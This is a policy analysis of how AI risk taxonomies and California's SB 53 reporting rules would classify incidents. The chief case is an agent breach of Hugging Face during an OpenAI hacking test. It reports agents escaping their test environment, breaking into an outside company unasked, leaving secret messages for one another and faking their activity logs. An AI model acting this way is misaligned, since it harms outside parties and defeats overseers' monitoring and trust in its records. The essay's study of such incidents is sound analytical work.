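The domain scheme is closer to a list of subjects. Its seven domains, as listed by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, include privacy, misinformation, "malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The last two of these names describe causes, so the scheme mixes subjects and causes. A gang's cyberattack would go under malicious actors, while one that an AI agent launched unprompted would presumably go under failures.

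Within the malicious domain, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, "Cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm". The combined item in the Delphi study has almost the same wording. The repository's system for addressing inconsistent terminology therefore includes a category broader than any in the company frameworks, which at least keep pathogens and malware separate.

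Chin's 2025 paper instead describes each risk by its values on seven dimensions. The table lists the question behind each dimension and Chin's values for three risks.

| Dimension | Question | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did somebody mean to cause harm, or was it an accident? | Intentional | Intentional | Variable |
| Competency | Did the model succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent | Competent | Competent |
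| Entity | Do people act, or an AI, or both? | Humans | Variable | AI |
| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent, or from interactions that nobody can trace to one agent? | Single-agent | Single-agent | Single-agent |
| Linearity | Does one step lead to the next, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved in the activity, or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
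| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order | First-order | First-order |

Other cases show the later dimensions more clearly. Chin uses the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when one very large sell order and the trading programs that reacted to it briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. The crash was multi-agent because no single program caused it, and non-linear because the programs amplified one another's selling. To illustrate order, Chin imagines AI putting many people out of work, a first-order effect, which then leads to political instability, a second-order effect.

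The advantage of sorting risks by cause is that each cause points to certain measures, whatever the subject. Intentional harm calls for checks on customers, and accidents call for investigations into what failed. If the AI itself is acting, people need to be able to see what it is doing.

Some of Chin's values are doubtful. The paper defines "internalised" harm as harm that stays mostly with people directly involved in the activity, but the victims of a bioweapon are usually bystanders, and Hugging Face was also a bystander. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the paper assigns no probabilities or severities. The second limit matters more for extreme risks, because a prank on a school website and an attack on a power grid could have the same seven values.

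### Five scenarios

Suppose that five things happen:

- **Novice bioterror.** A man with no training gets a chatbot to coach him through growing a known pathogen, and he releases it.
- **State espionage.** An intelligence service has a model break into an aircraft maker and copy its designs.
- **Criminal ransomware.** A gang has a model encrypt a hospital's files, then demands money.
- **Unasked breach.** An agent breaks into an outside company during an internal test, as in the Hugging Face case.
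- **Laboratory accident.** A vaccine researcher asks a model how to grow a virus and gets sound advice. A seal fails, and the virus escapes.

None of the three sources sorts these cases, so the placements below are the most natural reading of each scheme's definitions.

| Scenario | Subject list | Bengio and colleagues | MIT, causal scheme | MIT, domain scheme | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice bioterror | CBRN | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Cyberattacks and weapons | Intentional, by humans |
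| State espionage | Cyber | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Cyberattacks and weapons | Intentional, by humans |
| Criminal ransomware | Cyber | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Cyberattacks and weapons | Intentional, by humans |
| Unasked breach | Cyber, or loss of control if listed | Malfunction | AI, intent unclear, mostly before deployment | AI system failures | Intent unclear, by AI, perhaps multi-agent |
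| Laboratory accident | CBRN, if the entry includes accidents | No obvious place | Human, unintentional, after deployment | No obvious place | Unintentional, by humans |

A plain subject list puts the unasked breach with espionage and ransomware, and the laboratory accident with bioterror. All the other schemes separate both pairs. They then put bioterror, espionage and ransomware together, although one of these could start a pandemic and the other two could not. (Bengio and colleagues separate bioterror from the others one level down, by subject.)

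Whether it is worse to group different causes together or different subjects together depends on what the list is for. A company that wants to stop strangers from misusing its model has good reason to treat bioterror and ransomware alike up to a point, since identity checks and account monitoring help against both. These measures don't address a breach that a model carries out without being asked. But the cause hardly mattered to Hugging Face's engineers, who had to close the way in, rebuild machines and replace credentials, just as they would have if a criminal gang had broken in.

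The subject list works best for the laboratory accident. The virus is equally dangerous whether a terrorist released it or a seal failed, and the same hospitals and vaccine makers have to respond. Reviewing the experiment beforehand could prevent either, which is probably why the US government's 2026 biology policy is based more on what an experiment could produce than on who is doing it. The cause-based schemes don't fit this case well because the model did what a good assistant should do. Even Chin's competency dimension doesn't quite fit, since the model succeeded at something its user and its developer both wanted.

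If the advice had been wrong, the same accident would count as a malfunction for Bengio and colleagues and as incompetence for Chin. It might also move from "human" to "AI" in MIT's causal scheme. Its subject category would stay the same. An investigator might need months to establish whether the advice or the seal was to blame, and until then nobody could confidently classify the accident by cause.

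None of the schemes separates espionage from ransomware, either. The two crimes differ a good deal in practice, because a spy wants to stay hidden while an extortionist has to make contact. The Hugging Face breach resembled espionage in its effects more than anything else on the list. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose. He said people would "likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. There was no obvious equivalent to those penalties when OpenAI's models did it, although California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

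### When nobody knows the cause

The strongest practical objection to sorting by cause is that the first people to respond often don't know the cause. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. It guessed that someone had either defeated a commercial model's safeguards or downloaded an unrestricted model. In either case, someone would have intended the attack. Anyone classifying the incident by cause that day would very likely have chosen malicious use, and would have had to reclassify it five days later when OpenAI came forward.

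Classifying the breach by harm held up better. On 20 July, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) labelled it a direct harm to property and organisational assets, and OpenAI's announcement the next day did not make that label wrong.

Safeguards have the same problem. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the engineers. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines.

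Identifying who or what caused an incident may not establish whether it was intentional. OpenAI describes its models as fixated on solving the test. An employee of Hugging Face who worked on its later analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That suggests an accident, but METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which in a person would be good evidence of a guilty mind. MIT's causal scheme has the value "other" for such cases, but people would learn little from a large number of incidents marked "other". The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of real incidents, has applied the MIT scheme automatically and calls its description of the scheme provisional.

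An incident may also have several causes. The agents broke out, but OpenAI had also switched off the filters, built a test environment that failed to contain them and missed the warnings. An entry marked "AI" would be true but would leave out what OpenAI did, which is the part a company can most easily fix. Chin allows for "a combination of humans and AI", which is more accurate but gives less guidance about what to change.

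The problem becomes worse when a legal duty depends on the cause. The fourth kind of reportable incident in California involves a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July and found each of them uncertain:

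- The models had got past restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, and apparently not deception or an attack on a real company.
- The harm was so limited that any link to a future catastrophe was remote.

KQED reads the law as simply excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, because the exclusion depends on what the evaluation was meant to bring out.

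The evidence about faked logs makes deception much more likely than it looked in July. But METR's findings came out in late August, and a developer has only 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. OpenAI may have known more at the time than the public and the state did. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report is to explain why the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of reporting is to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it first. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report, and add events that reveal advanced abilities in high-risk domains such as biology and cyber. This would bring subject categories back into the law, largely because a company can recognise a cyber incident on the day it happens.

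### Tests and agencies

Most tests measure a model's ability in a subject. ExploitGym measured hacking, and a high score means that a model could help a criminal or escape containment by itself, but it doesn't show which is more likely. Tests of a model's virology knowledge have the same limitation, since a terrorist and a vaccine researcher might ask for the same advice.

Testing for causes is possible but harder. OpenAI's later test with planted targets measured what a model tends to do, which is much closer to the cause, but it covered only one kind of temptation in one subject. MIRI explained in 2024 that testing for autonomy is harder than testing for misuse because it has to establish everything the model can do, rather than just what a person can get out of it.

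*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the whole route to harm, using methods from nuclear power and spaceflight. It criticizes current assessments for relying on selective testing of commonly cited hazards. Under its method, assessors start from features of the AI system, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and rate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. This could catch a case like the laboratory accident, which testers looking for terrorists would not think to include. But one of the features is the system's knowledge of particular domains, so assessors would still need subject experts such as virologists and security engineers.

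Government agencies are also mostly organised by subject, for the same reason. An agency for malicious use would need experts on pathogens, malware, nerve agents and election fraud, and an agency for malfunctions would need nearly all the same kinds of experts.

California mixes sorting by cause with sorting by subject. SB 53 defines reportable incidents partly by cause, but developers report them through a page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. If a model deceived its developer during work on viruses, the report would go to a cybersecurity office, which could presumably pass it on but might not be the best judge of its urgency.

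A simple improvement would be to sort reports by subject when they arrive, so that they reach someone who understands them, and to record the cause separately, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. The reporting form already has to cover one fact of this kind, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of its model. Investigators could fill in the rest later and correct any mistakes.
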